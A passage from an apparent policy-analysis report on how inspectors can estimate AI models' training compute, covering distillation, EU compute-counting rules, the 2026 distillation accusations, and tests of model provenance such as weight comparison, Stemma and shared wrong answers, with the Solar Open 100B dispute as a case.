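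Even a newly fitted curve can't correct for methods that only the hidden model's developer has. If those methods make the developer three times as efficient as the open models on the curve, the estimate will be three times the true figure. The error depends on how far ahead the developer is and how fast efficiency improves. With a six-month lead over the open models, the estimate would be too high by a factor of 1.7 if efficiency improves 3× a year, 2.4 at 6×, 4 at 16× and almost 8 at 60×. With a one-year lead, the factor equals the yearly gain.

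Developers working at about the same time can differ greatly in efficiency. A critic in the discussion of *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compared DeepMind's Gopher models from 2021 with two families of open models from 2023, Cerebras-GPT and Pythia. Gopher reached the same scores on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, with about a tenth of the compute, although it was two years older. The post's author suggested that the reason might be DeepMind's data, which included about 20 times as much text from books. A curve fitted to the 2023 models would have overestimated Gopher's compute by a factor of about ten. Correcting for the difference in dates would not have fixed this, because the older model was the more efficient one.

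Developers of open-weight models often publish enough to calculate pretraining compute but say little about reinforcement learning, so a new curve fitted to these models may still mix the two. Some developers also train on answers from closed models, which makes their models look more efficient than they would otherwise. A curve fitted to those models would underestimate the compute used by a developer that trained without such answers.

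An inspector could fit separate curves to the most and least efficient recent open models and report the range between them. The range would show how much known training methods differ, but the model's actual training compute could fall outside it. A developer with better unpublished methods would have used less compute than the lower curve suggests, and a wasteful one could have used more than the upper curve does.

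## Distillation: capability taken from another model

A developer can cheaply raise a model's scores through distillation, which means training it on the outputs of a stronger model. The stronger model is called the teacher and the other the student. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), leading developers routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions for customers. Distillation makes an inspector's job harder because part of the student's ability comes from the teacher's training run, which may have taken place at another company.

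### Learning from probabilities and from text

Ordinary training text shows a model only which token actually came next. A teacher can supply more than that, because it gives a probability for every possible token. Suppose a training text reads "Something howled at the moon. It was a" and the next word is "dog". The two models might give these probabilities:

| Next word | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|
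| wolf | 70% | 50% |
| dog | 20% | 40% |
| coyote | 10% | 10% |

Shi, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Distillation Detection for Open-weights Models*, give the usual training formula, which for one example is

loss = (1 − λ) × hard loss + λ × soft loss

The hard loss compares the student's prediction with the actual word. Here it is −ln(0.4), or about 0.92. The soft loss measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's, usually with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when they match:

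0.7 × ln(0.7/0.5) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.4) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.1) ≈ 0.10

The developer sets λ between 0 and 1. At 0 the student learns nothing from the teacher, and at 1 it learns only from the teacher. In this example, the hard loss pushes up the student's probability for "dog", while the soft loss pushes it down toward 20% and raises the probability for "wolf". A single sentence gives the student evidence that "wolf" is the most likely word, which it would otherwise have to learn from many similar sentences.

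Outsiders often can't get these probabilities from a closed model, but they can send the teacher many questions, save the answers and train the student on them as ordinary text. Each answer contains less information than the full probabilities would. However, outsiders can choose questions on the skills they want the student to learn, ask for step-by-step reasoning and throw away wrong answers.

A teacher can also help without writing any of the student's training text. Anthropic says that some distillers collect tasks for reinforcement learning, and that one used Claude models to grade answers against a rubric. The student then trains on its own answers, and the teacher supplies the scores.

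### More capability than the student's compute would buy

The teacher's developer spent compute on everything needed to reach a skill, including pretraining on a huge amount of mostly irrelevant text and, in reinforcement learning, many failed attempts. The student trains on the finished solutions. In the equation E = C × A from the previous section, distillation raises A, the capability the student's developer gets from each FLOP.

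Erben and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment with GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Models had previously needed about 34 billion parameters to score 80%. In the experiment, researchers trained small models on synthetic data, meaning text written by other models. A model with 1.3 billion parameters improved from 45% to 68%, and the extra training used only about 2% as much compute as its original training. Even a model with 125 million parameters reached 63%.

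An inspector who tested the 1.3-billion-parameter model before and after this training would greatly overestimate the compute added. The training raised the developer's total compute to only 1.02 times what it had been, but the model's GSM8K score rose by 23 points. If GSM8K scores rose by 17 points for every tenfold increase in compute, as scores on the harder MATH Level 5 do, that gain would suggest the developer had used about 22 times as much compute.

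The effect is largest on tests that resemble the teacher's answers. Erben and colleagues note that small models seem less flexible across subjects than larger ones, and they cite research suggesting that reasoning improves on a broader range of tests only above about 1.6 billion parameters. A model that does far better in one subject than in others is therefore suspicious. A small student may also reason well but know few obscure facts, because its size still limits how much it can store. Reinforcement learning can produce the same gap between reasoning and knowledge, so the gap is a reason to ask about the training data but doesn't prove distillation.

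Some uses of other models have much smaller effects. For Tülu 405B, a model based on Llama 3.1 405B, the research institute AllenAI had several models answer the same prompts and used another model to rate the answers. It then trained Tülu to prefer the better ones. Erben and colleagues calculate that this step took about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, compared with 4 × 10^25 for Llama 3.1 405B. They report that the average score rose from 58.2 to 61.2. This is a large gain per FLOP, but it would hardly change an estimate of the model's total compute.

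### An estimate that matches neither training run

Suppose a developer uses 10^26 FLOP to train a teacher with 400 billion active parameters. The developer has the teacher write 250 billion tokens of answers and uses the best tenth in training a student. The student's own training takes 10^24 FLOP. An inspector tests the student, looks up its score on a curve fitted to models trained without a teacher, and estimates its training compute at 10^25 FLOP.

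This is ten times the student's training compute and a tenth of the teacher's. Adding the runs together doesn't produce the inspector's figure either. Writing the answers takes about two operations per active parameter for each token:

2 × 4 × 10^11 × 2.5 × 10^11 = 2 × 10^23 FLOP

| What the total includes | Total | Compared with the limits |
|---|---|---|
| The student's training | 1.0 × 10^24 | At MIRI's limit, below the EU's |
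| The student's training and writing the data | 1.2 × 10^24 | Above MIRI's limit, below the EU's |
| Both of these and the teacher's training | 1.01 × 10^26 | Above MIRI's, the EU's and California's |

The table compares only the numbers, since each set of rules has its own way of counting.

The estimate would also change with the test. The student might score like a model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP on questions close to the teacher's answers, and like one trained with 2 × 10^24 FLOP on unrelated questions. All three totals would stay the same. To correct the estimate, the inspector would have to know how much the student gained from its teacher on that particular test, and the inspector can't learn this from the score alone.

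### Whose compute should count?

The simplest rule is to count only the compute used to train the student, because the developer has those records and the rule treats distillation like any other improvement in data. But a developer could then train a student with close to the abilities of a 10^26 FLOP model and report only 10^24 FLOP. A compute threshold meant to pick out the most capable models would miss the student.

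Counting the teacher's training too would close this gap, but it usually exaggerates how much compute the student's abilities represent. If the developer in the example made ten such students, each would have a total of just over 10^26 FLOP, although all the work together took only about 1.1 × 10^26. A student might also have learned only a narrow skill from the teacher, and Erben and colleagues see no reliable way to work out what share of a teacher's compute a student's improvement represents. Such a rule would also need a cutoff, because ordinary web text now includes so much AI-written material that almost every new model has learned something from older ones.

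Erben and colleagues recommend a position in between. They would ask whether a computation directly updates the final model's parameters, and whether it creates training inputs that depend on the model's current state. If either answer is yes, the computation counts. Applied to distillation, their recommendations are:

- If a fixed teacher supplies probabilities during training, count the compute for running the teacher but not for training it.
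- If the two models improve each other during training, count the training of both.
- If another model writes text that developers could reuse to train other models, count neither the writing nor that model's training.

They leave out reusable text partly because it is hard to tell whether a dataset contains synthetic text, let alone which model wrote it. A developer may also generate ten answers or a hundred to get one good example, so the same example can take very different amounts of compute to produce. They cite UltraFeedback as a dataset with complicated origins, since its creators used 17 models, many of them closed and with unknown training compute. They also don't want the total to depend on whether a company generates its data or buys it.

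The distinction between probabilities and text can make a huge difference to the total. Suppose the same 400-billion-parameter teacher helps to train a student with 8 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens. The student's own training takes

6 × 8 × 10^9 × 10^12 = 4.8 × 10^22 FLOP

Running the teacher to get its probabilities takes

2 × 4 × 10^11 × 10^12 = 8 × 10^23 FLOP

With probabilities, the total would be about 8.5 × 10^23 FLOP. If the teacher had instead written the trillion tokens as reusable text, it would have used about as much compute, but the total would be only 4.8 × 10^22 FLOP. That is 18 times less and would put the student below the 10^23 FLOP at which the EU's basic duties start. The reason for treating the two cases differently also looks weak when the teacher and the training text are fixed, since a developer could store and reuse the probabilities too. Erben and colleagues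 acknowledge that how to account for distillation is unsettled.

They also point out that their approach to synthetic text may conflict with the AI Act. Recital 111, an explanatory passage in the Act, includes synthetic data generation in training compute, and the European Commission followed it in its July 2025 guidelines. In the example with the 10^26 FLOP teacher, the developer would therefore have to count all 2 × 10^23 FLOP used to generate the text, although it kept only a tenth of that text.

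The law blog Technology's Legal Edge (2025) interprets the guidelines as going further for distilled and compressed versions of a model. Under this interpretation, the developer has to include the original model's training compute, so a small version still counts as general-purpose if the original did. If the same principle applies to the 10^25 threshold, the student in the example would be presumed to pose a systemic risk. Including the original's compute is practical when one company makes both models, but a company that distills a competitor's closed model usually doesn't know how much compute the competitor used.

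According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the guidelines are not legally binding, though the Commission will base its enforcement on them. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, and each case still needs its own assessment.

Even the compute used to generate the data is hard to count when the teacher belongs to another company. The teacher runs on that company's chips, so the computation doesn't appear in the student developer's hardware logs. The developer knows how many tokens it bought, but it can't convert them into FLOP without the teacher's number of active parameters, which companies rarely publish.

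### Testing a student for its teacher

If the teacher matters to the legal total, an inspector needs to find out whether there was one. Shi and colleagues developed a test that requires the student's weights and API access to several possible teachers, but not the training data or the teachers' weights. For image classifiers, the test works as follows.

1. Train a separate program to generate artificial images that the student classifies confidently. This step uses statistics stored inside the student, so the inspector needs its weights.
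2. Show the images to the student and to each possible teacher, and record the probabilities they give for each class.
3. Calculate the KL divergence between the student's probabilities and each teacher's. A smaller divergence gives a higher score.
4. Average the scores over all the images and choose the teacher with the highest average.

For image generators, the researchers gave the student and the possible teachers an empty prompt and the same random starting noise, then compared the resulting pictures.

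| Students tested | Possible teachers | Random guessing | Correct with 1 input | Correct with 100 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifiers of small images (CIFAR-10) | 4 | 25% | 62% | 87% |
| Classifiers of photographs (ImageNet) | 3 | 33% | 47% | 75% |
| Image generators | 3 | 33% | 89% | 100% |

The existing techniques that the researchers adapted for comparison did worse. On ImageNet, most of them were about as accurate as guessing.

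These results come from a multiple-choice test in which one option was always right. In a real inspection, the true teacher may not be on the list, or there may not have been a teacher, and the test would still pick the closest candidate. Shi and colleagues also tried a yes-or-no version on 30 pairs of image generators, ten of which were teacher and student. It was right 86% of the time with 50 images and 80% with 100. Always answering "no" would have been right 67% of the time.

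The test can fail when the teacher had only a modest influence. If λ was below 0.5, a student could be at least as close to an unrelated model with the same architecture as to its own teacher. An inspector could then accuse the wrong company. A developer could try to hide a teacher by mixing in more ordinary training data, although it would probably lose some of the benefit of distillation.

Shi and colleagues left tests on language models for future work. Their method compares the probabilities that classifiers assign to a fixed list of classes, but a language model's API may return only text. Language models also write long answers, and the same model can answer differently each time. The accuracy figures for images are therefore weak evidence of how well an inspector could trace a chatbot's teacher.

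For mixture-of-experts language models, researchers have proposed comparing which experts handle which kinds of input, because a student may inherit its teacher's division of labour. A direct comparison requires access to the internals of both models, so if the teacher is closed, its owner would have to cooperate.

### Clues in the student's writing

An inspector with only black-box access can look for a teacher's patterns in the student's text. One way is to give several possible teachers the same prompts, train a classifier to tell their answers apart, and run the classifier on the student's answers. The evidence would be stronger if the student shared unusual patterns, such as a rare phrase or an odd way of laying out a proof, with only one teacher.

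This approach has the same multiple-choice problem, because a classifier trained on five companies' models will usually assign the student to one of the five, even if the teacher was a different model. The student and the supposed teacher may also have learned the same habits from the same websites, or the teacher may have learned them from a third model. A developer can remove many of these habits by having another model rewrite the teacher's answers before training the student on them. And if the teacher only graded the student's answers, the student may have picked up little of its style.

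A model's claim that another company made it is weak evidence of distillation, though people often take it as proof. The web contains many copied conversations in which a chatbot introduces itself as ChatGPT or Claude. A model trained on web pages learns which names usually follow "I am", and it may repeat one of them if its developer didn't teach it a different answer. This can happen even if the developer never queried the other company's model.

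An inspector should conclude little from a model calling itself ChatGPT. Suppose, using made-up figures, that 20% of the models under suspicion are distilled from ChatGPT, and that 40% of those and 20% of the others sometimes call themselves ChatGPT. Out of 100 models, 8 distilled ones and 16 others would give the name, so a model that gives it would have a one-in-three chance of being distilled from ChatGPT, up from one in five.

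A model that identifies itself correctly may still have been trained on another model's outputs. Its developer can delete the teacher's name from the training data, add a few examples with the correct name, or put the correct name in the hidden instructions that the model reads before each conversation. A better test is whether the two models make the same unusual mistakes. The next section covers that test, along with evidence that one model's weights were derived from another's.

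### The accusations of 2026

OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distillation in a memo to the US House Select Committee on China on 12 February 2026. As the Taipei Times (2026) reported, OpenAI described "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on the work of American developers. It said it had detected new methods of evading its defences against misuse of its models' outputs. OpenAI had begun raising the issue privately shortly after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025.

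Anthropic published a more detailed accusation on 23 February. It said three Chinese companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to exchange more than 16 million messages and replies with Claude, violating Anthropic's terms of service and its ban on commercial access from China.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Skills it was allegedly after |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, rewording politically sensitive replies |
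| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, data analysis, computer use, vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding, tool use |

All the evidence Anthropic describes comes from accounts and traffic. Anthropic matched internet addresses and request details to the companies, and in some cases other firms had seen the same activity on their own platforms. The DeepSeek accounts shared payment methods and sent requests at coordinated times. Many of their prompts asked Claude to write out, step by step, the reasoning behind an answer that was already complete. Details of the Moonshot requests matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Anthropic noticed the MiniMax campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training, and says that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of that Claude model's release.

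Anthropic doesn't mention any test of the finished Chinese models. Its evidence, if accurate, shows that the companies collected Claude's answers on a large scale, but not how many of those answers went into a particular model or how much they improved it. Anthropic's post also describes the records without reproducing them, so outsiders can't check the attribution.

Google and xAI have made similar accusations, according to Yusuf Mahmood's testimony for a House committee hearing in April 2026. The same month, ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reported on a memo by White House science adviser Michael Kratsios. He warned that distillation lets foreign developers release products that seem to match American ones on selected benchmarks at a fraction of the cost.

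Anthropic argues that much of Chinese developers' rapid progress depends on American models, so people are wrong to take it as a sign that US limits on chip exports don't work. If Anthropic is right, an inspector who estimated these developers' training compute from their models' scores would overestimate it. But Anthropic competes with these developers and supports the export limits, and it gives no measurement of how much distillation contributed.

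The number of exchanges alone can't settle this. Suppose each of Moonshot's 3.4 million exchanges contained 5,000 tokens, or 17 billion in all. Training a model with Kimi K2's 32 billion active parameters on all of them would take

6 × 32 × 10^9 × 17 × 10^9 ≈ 3.3 × 10^21 FLOP

That is about a thousandth of the compute that Moonshot used to pretrain Kimi K2, so it would barely change the compute total. It could still raise the model's scores a lot. In the GSM8K experiment, 2% more compute added 23 points, and a developer that wanted only a few specific skills might need even less.

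Account records can help an inspector only when the teacher is behind another company's API. Even then, the distiller can hide its requests among other traffic. Anthropic found one reseller running more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixing distillers' requests with those of ordinary customers. A developer that downloads an open-weight teacher can run it on its own chips, and then only the developer would have records of the distillation.

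## Testing whether one model descends from another

A developer can copy an existing model's weights and train them a little further, and the copy then has abilities that cost its developer almost no compute. Suppose a company downloads Llama 3.1 405B and fine-tunes it on a billion tokens. The run takes

6 × 4.05 × 10^11 × 10^9 ≈ 2.4 × 10^21 FLOP

The company's chip logs would show only 2.4 × 10^21 FLOP, about 1/16,000 of the roughly 4 × 10^25 FLOP that Meta used to train the parent model. An estimate based on the model's test scores would be close to Meta's figure. Both figures would be right, but an inspector who didn't know about the parent model might conclude that the company had hidden an enormous training run.

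Unlike a distilled student, a child model starts from its parent's weights, and the European Commission's guidelines add the parent's training compute to the child's total. Finding the parent can also give an inspector a better compute estimate than any test score. If the parent is a well-documented open-weight model, its compute may be known to within a few percent. That figure is a minimum for the child's total, which may be much higher if the developer added a lot of further training.

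Developers often don't say where their weights came from. On Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open-weight models, the field for naming a parent model is optional and nobody verifies it. *modelDNA* (2026) reports that over 60% of the models there document no parent.

### Comparing the weights

If an inspector can download both models, the most direct test is to compare their weights. Training normally starts from random weights, so two models trained separately with the same architecture end up with largely unrelated weights in the same positions, even if they behave alike. Fine-tuning usually changes each weight only slightly, so a fine-tuned model's weights stay close to those of the original.

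A common measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers are proportional to each other and about 0 when they are unrelated. But training makes some parts of models look alike even when the models are unrelated. Thakur and Khoury (2026), in *Training Leaves Traces*, found such a shared pattern in the blocks that make up a language model. They subtract it, compare what is left, and judge the result against scores for independently trained models.

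In tests on small networks and on GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, every true descendant scored higher than every unrelated model. The descendants included models that developers had changed in four ways:

- fine-tuning the weights
- training a small set of additional numbers and merging them into the weights (a method called LoRA)
- deleting some of the parameters
- storing the parameters with less precision

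The method correctly scored distilled models as unrelated to their teachers, since they share the teacher's behaviour but not its weights. Thakur and Khoury's test on public models covered only three related and seven unrelated versions of Llama 2, and they classified all ten correctly. The method also needs models with compatible architectures.

An inspector doesn't have to download whole models. The *modelDNA* tool samples 100 to 300 megabytes of weights, compared with about 15 gigabytes for a full model with 7 billion parameters. It returns one of eight verdicts with a probability, and it can decline to decide. It can also take apart merged models, whose developers have blended the weights of several parents. Suppose a developer blends two fine-tuned versions, A and B, of the same base model. For each parameter,

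child's change from the base = a × A's change + b × B's change

These millions of equations have only two unknowns, a and b, so the tool can solve for the proportions. For one merge with a published recipe, its estimates were within 0.011 of the true values. An inspector applying the Commission's guidelines would need this list of parents to add up the compute.

Most similarity scores don't show which model came first, because comparing A with B gives the same number as comparing B with A. *Witness Overlap* (2026) proposes using a third model from the same family as a witness. Separate fine-tuning runs tend to push the weights in unrelated directions. If the parent is at (0, 0), one child might be at (1, 0) and another at (0, 1). The angle between the lines to the other two models is then 90° at the parent but only 45° at either child. So if we don't know which of two models is the parent,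 the one with the wider angle is the better candidate.

In this simple picture, the test fails if the witness descends from the first child. With the witness at (1, 1), for example, the wider angle is at the child, so the test wrongly identifies the child as the parent. An inspector would therefore need to know something about the family before choosing a witness.

Another way to test descent is to examine what the models have learned. Fine-tuning raises the probability that a model gives to the fine-tuning text. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) is based on the expectation that later descendants inherit this increase, and uses it to rebuild a family tree. One intended user is a customer who wants to check that each update to a model still descends from the base model named in the contract.

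These methods deal mainly with ordinary changes to a model, but a developer could try to hide which model theirs came from. For example, the developer could reorder the network's internal units along with their connections. The model would give the same answers, but its weights would be in different positions, so an inspector would have to realign the units before comparing the weights directly.

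### Comparing answers through an API

Investigators cannot compare weights if the suspect model is available only through an API. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) introduces a test that needs only the models' answers.

1. Collect short, unfinished sentences, such as "Scholars carefully examined the fragile". Several chatbots wrote the prompts, which were 5 to 20 words long. The researchers avoided openings like "To be or not to", which almost every model would continue in the same way.
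2. Give the prompts to the suspect, the possible parents and some control models, which are similar kinds of model that are clearly not the suspect's ancestors. Record only the first token of each answer.
3. For each possible parent and control, calculate the agreement rate, the share of prompts on which it gives the same token as the suspect.
4. Find the model with the highest agreement rate. If it is a control, stop and report that the test found no parent.
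5. If it is a possible parent, use a z-test to check whether its lead over each other model could be due to chance.
6. Name it as the parent only if its lead passes every one of these tests.

In its usual form, the z-test calculates

z = (μ1 − μ2)/√(2 × p × (1 − p)/T)

where μ1 and μ2 are the two agreement rates, p is their average and T is the number of prompts. Suppose the suspect agrees with a possible parent on 50% of 3,000 prompts and with a control on 45%. Then z is about 3.9, and a lead that large would arise by chance less than once in 10,000 trials. With only 500 prompts, the same rates give a z of about 1.6 and a probability of almost 6%, which is just too high for the usual 5% limit.

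Running more tests raises the chance of at least one false positive. The researchers therefore use the Holm–Bonferroni method. With nine comparisons, it requires the smallest p-value to be at most 0.05/9, the next at most 0.05/8, and so on up to 0.05 for the largest.

Nikolić and colleagues tried this on two sets of models from Hugging Face. One had 10 pretrained models of 1 to 4 billion parameters and their 100 fine-tuned descendants. The other had 57 pretrained models of under a billion parameters and included 383 known parent–child pairs. Precision is the share of the test's positive results that were right, and recall is the share of true descendants whose parent it found.

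| Prompts | Models with 1–4 billion parameters | Models with under 1 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 100% precision, 81% recall | 95% precision, 56% recall |
| 1,000 | 99% precision, 86% recall | 94% precision, 68% recall |
| 2,000 | 98% precision, 89% recall | 92% precision, 77% recall |

With 3,000 prompts, precision was 90–95% and recall 80–90%. With more prompts, the test found more parents but also gave more false verdicts, because it began to detect weaker similarities unrelated to descent. The 5% limit covers only false verdicts caused by chance in the choice of prompts, not those caused by models being alike for another reason, such as similar training data. For instance, GPT-2 large and GPT-2 medium, which are separate models from the same developer, agreed on 64% of the prompts, compared with an average of 33% among the pretrained models.

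The controls must show how much agreement is normal between unrelated models. When the researchers used only four random controls, precision fell to 55% for the larger models and below 10% for the smaller ones, which included specialist models for subjects such as medicine. Two independent medical models may give similar answers because their subject leaves little choice in how to answer, and only another medical model used as a control would reveal this.

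The task is easier when an inspector already suspects a particular parent. Precision in that case was close to 100%, although the wrong parents in the experiment were random models rather than close relatives of the right one. The researchers also found that they could cut the number of prompts from 3,000 to 500, with similar accuracy, by choosing prompts on which known models disagree.

The largest models in this study had about 4 billion parameters, so the study is weak evidence for models hundreds of times that size. It also assumed the developer wasn't trying to evade the test. *TokenPrint* (2026) compares the outputs of 32 models, some of which share training data and methods but not weights. More closely related models get higher similarity scores, but the paper doesn't claim to establish exact provenance because outputs can't reliably show it.

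### Stemma's test of stable wrong answers

The agreement test can fail if the models receive their prompts in different formats. A pretrained model continues a text, while a chatbot's software usually wraps each question in hidden formatting and instructions. These additions can change the first token of an answer even when the underlying model is the same. In *Stemma*, Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026) avoid much of this problem by using multiple-choice questions, where differently worded answers can still count as the same choice.

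1. Give the possible parent 3,000 questions from the MMLU benchmark, with the answer options in four different orders.
2. Keep the questions on which it prefers the same wrong answer in more than half of the orders. A right answer would be poor evidence, since many unrelated models also know it.
3. Drop questions on which an unrelated model usually makes the same mistake.
4. Rank the rest by how strongly the parent prefers its wrong answer and how rarely the unrelated model chooses it. Keep the top 40.
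5. Ask the suspect these 40 questions in all four orders. Its score is the share of the 160 answers that match the parent's mistakes.

In one example, the parent was Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B. Its chatbot version chose the same answer as the parent on 39 of the 40 selected questions. Qwen3-1.7B, a separately trained model, did so on 10, as expected from random guessing among four options. With 40 random MMLU questions, the figures were 32 and 21, so most of the gap between the two models came from how the questions were selected.

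Zhang and colleagues tested 770 pairs drawn from 56 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. They also ran the test of Nikolić and colleagues on the same pairs, but used only its agreement rate and not its comparison with controls. The table reports accuracy as AUC and detection rate. AUC is the chance that a random related pair scores higher than a random unrelated pair, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The detection rate is the share of related pairs identified when at most 1% of unrelated pairs are wrongly identified as related.

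| Prompt format | Measure | Stemma | Agreement rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each model's recommended format | AUC | 0.967 | 0.556 |
| Each model's recommended format | Detection rate | 87.8% | 19.4% |
| Plain text for every model | AUC | 0.965 | 0.988 |
| Plain text for every model | Detection rate | 89.8% | 81.6% |

Most of Stemma's advantage comes from handling different formats. With plain text throughout, the older method ranks pairs slightly better overall, although Stemma finds more of the related pairs at a low false positive rate. Stemma also remained accurate when the researchers gave the suspect models different hidden instructions, retrieved documents or amounts of randomness, with an AUC of 0.995 on 1,260 pairs.

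A false-positive rate of 1% may still be too high for an inspector who tests a suspect against many possible parents. With 50 unrelated candidates and independent errors, the chance of at least one false match is about 40%. The rate is also uncertain, because 1% of the experiment's 672 unrelated pairs is only six. Stemma counts any two models in the same family as related, so a match could mean that one descends from the other or that both descend from the same parent.

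The test needs the possible parent's probabilities for each answer option. For a closed parent, such as Anthropic's Claude models, the inspector would probably need the owner's help to get them. Because the MMLU questions are public, a developer could defeat the test by training its model to answer them differently. Zhang and colleagues suggest private questions as a partial remedy and warn against basing an accusation on Stemma scores alone.

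### Shared mistakes on rare facts

The obscure questions that Li wrote to estimate model size can also reveal relationships between closed models. Two unrelated models may both know that the town of Eliot, Maine, dates from 1810, because both read it somewhere. But if neither knows and both answer 1794, the coincidence is harder to explain. Li uses the 400 questions in tiers 5 and 6 and calculates

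shared-mistake rate = questions with the same wrong answer / questions both models get wrong

Refusals don't count as wrong answers. Among pairs of models from different companies with at least ten questions that both got wrong, the median rate was zero and the mean was 0.02. Li proposes cut-offs at 0.30 and 0.10. A rate of at least 0.30 suggests that two models use the same weights with light changes, provided they also know many of the same facts. A rate from 0.10 to 0.30 suggests later training on a common ancestor, or distillation. A rate below 0.10 suggests that the models were trained independently, provided there are at least ten questions that both got wrong.

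The counts in this table follow from Li's published rates:

| Models | Same wrong answer | Rate | Li's category |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro | Count not given | 0.56 | Same weights |
| Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | 8 of 9 | 0.89 | Later training on a common base |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 | 2 of 15 | 0.13 | Borderline, later training |
| GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 Pro | 7 of 69 | 0.10 | Later training on a common base |
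| Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 | 3 of 33 | 0.09 | Independent training |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 | 0 of 15 | 0.00 | Independent training |

The Opus 4 result is convincing despite the small count, because unrelated models would be very unlikely to share eight mistakes out of nine. Anthropic also described Opus 4.1 as a post-training update. A single answer could change many of the other results. One more match would move Opus 4.5 and 4.6 above the 0.10 cut-off, and one fewer would move Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 below it. If we treat the questions as independent, a result of 2 out of 15 is compatible with a true rate from about 2% to 40%, which includes all three of Li's categories.

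Li's within-family comparisons rest on 7 to 71 questions each, and he calls the individual verdicts suggestive rather than conclusive. Claude models often refuse obscure questions, which leaves even fewer mistakes to compare. Nobody outside the companies can check most of the verdicts. For example, Li's results suggest that OpenAI trained GPT-5.1 separately from GPT-5, but they can't distinguish a new training run from a heavily changed base model.

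The strangest result across companies is for ERNIE 4.5, a model from the Chinese company Baidu. It had rates of 0.36 to 0.50 with GPT-4o, Llama 3 70B, Mistral and Alibaba's Qwen-Max, and it can't be a lightly changed copy of all four. Li suggests that Baidu trained it heavily on text from several models, which would make the result a sign of distillation rather than descent. Llama 3.1 70B also matched many other companies' models, perhaps because many developers used it to write training data.

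Li compared about 14,000 pairs of models from different companies, so a few high rates of shared wrong answers could be due to chance. GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 gave the same wrong answer on 8 of 21 questions, a rate of 0.38, which is within the range of sibling models. Li thinks the pair deserves a closer look but doesn't rule out an innocent explanation, such as both models having been trained on the same mistaken web page.

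Models can also share "wrong" answers because the answer key is wrong. If the key gives the wrong founding year for a college, every model that gives the right year is marked as making the same error. Li found and corrected several such errors, but any that remain would make accurate models look related. A large set of checked questions would reduce this risk and the uncertainty from small counts.

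### The dispute over Solar Open 100B

A public dispute in South Korea shows how a weight comparison can go wrong. On 30 December 2025 the company Upstage presented Solar Open 100B, a model it had built for a government programme to develop domestic AI, and said it had trained the model from scratch. Two days later Ko Suk-hyun, head of the AI company Sionic AI, claimed that Solar was a fine-tuned copy of GLM-4.5-Air, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI (ZDNet Korea, *Upstage Responds to Derivation Claim with Public Verification*).

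Ko's main evidence was the similarity between the two models' LayerNorm weights, scaling factors that keep the numbers inside a model from becoming too large or too small. *The Full Story of the Upstage Plagiarism Allegations* (Dong-A Ilbo, 2026) gives their cosine similarity as 0.989. Ko argued that independent models should score about 0.38, and that the match therefore proved Solar's layers came from GLM's.

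But LayerNorm weights usually start at 1 and stay near it, so cosine similarity is high for almost any pair of models. Take two short lists of weights:

- A: 1.1, 0.9, 1.1, 0.9
- B: 1.1, 1.1, 0.9, 0.9

The two lists have a cosine similarity of 0.99, although their ups and downs are unrelated. Pearson correlation subtracts each list's average first, leaving only the ups and downs, and here it is exactly zero. According to Dong-A Ilbo, the Pearson correlation between Solar's and GLM's LayerNorm weights was also close to zero. Upstage added that unrelated models, such as Llama 3 8B, reached a cosine similarity of 99%. Testing Ko's argument required unrelated models like these as controls.

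Upstage's chief executive, Kim Sung-hun, answered the other claims at a public session on 2 January. He pointed out that the LayerNorm weights make up only about 0.0004% of the model, but a true match in a small part of a model could still reveal its origin. His reply about the tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens, was stronger. Critics had said that Upstage took GLM's list of about 151,000 tokens and added 45,000 of its own. If so, all 151,000 should appear in Solar's list, but Kim said the two lists shared only about 80,000.

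Upstage also showed its training logs and saved copies of the model from different stages of training. These could provide better evidence of whether the model was trained from scratch than the finished weights can. A model with a vocabulary of 196,000 tokens and random weights should start with a loss of about 12.2, the natural logarithm of 196,000, because it gives every token roughly the same probability. A fine-tuned copy that kept its parent's tokenizer would start with a much lower loss. A developer could forge a graph of the loss, but it would be harder to forge a series of saved models that an inspector could run and compare.

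Independent experts mostly criticized the method rather than ruling on the model's origin. Lim Sung-bin, a statistician at Korea University, said in *Upstage Promises Verification after Claim It Copied Chinese AI Model*, an article in the newspaper Kookmin Ilbo, that a better test would use the variance of the weights and the absolute differences between them. He said he would be more suspicious if the unusually large or small values were in the same places in both models.

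Upstage stayed in the government programme and had reached the third round by October 2026. The number of servers for developing Solar had by then grown from 60 to 120, according to Kim Mi-jeong's ZDNet Korea interview with Lablup (2026), which helps Upstage run them. Staying in the programme isn't a formal finding about the weights, but the published evidence supports Upstage, because Ko's central statistic doesn't distinguish a copy from an independent model and the better statistic shows no match.

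### What a model reveals about its origin

Together, these tests can identify a likely parent, and weight comparison usually gives the strongest evidence. If the parent is an open-weight model, an inspector can use its published details to work out how much compute to add.

The tokenizer is another clue. An inspector can read the token list of an open-weight model directly, and can partly reconstruct a closed model's list from the number of tokens the API charges for different texts. Developers can legally reuse public tokenizers, so a shared list doesn't prove descent. They can also replace a model's tokenizer and retrain the affected weights, so descent is still possible when the lists differ.

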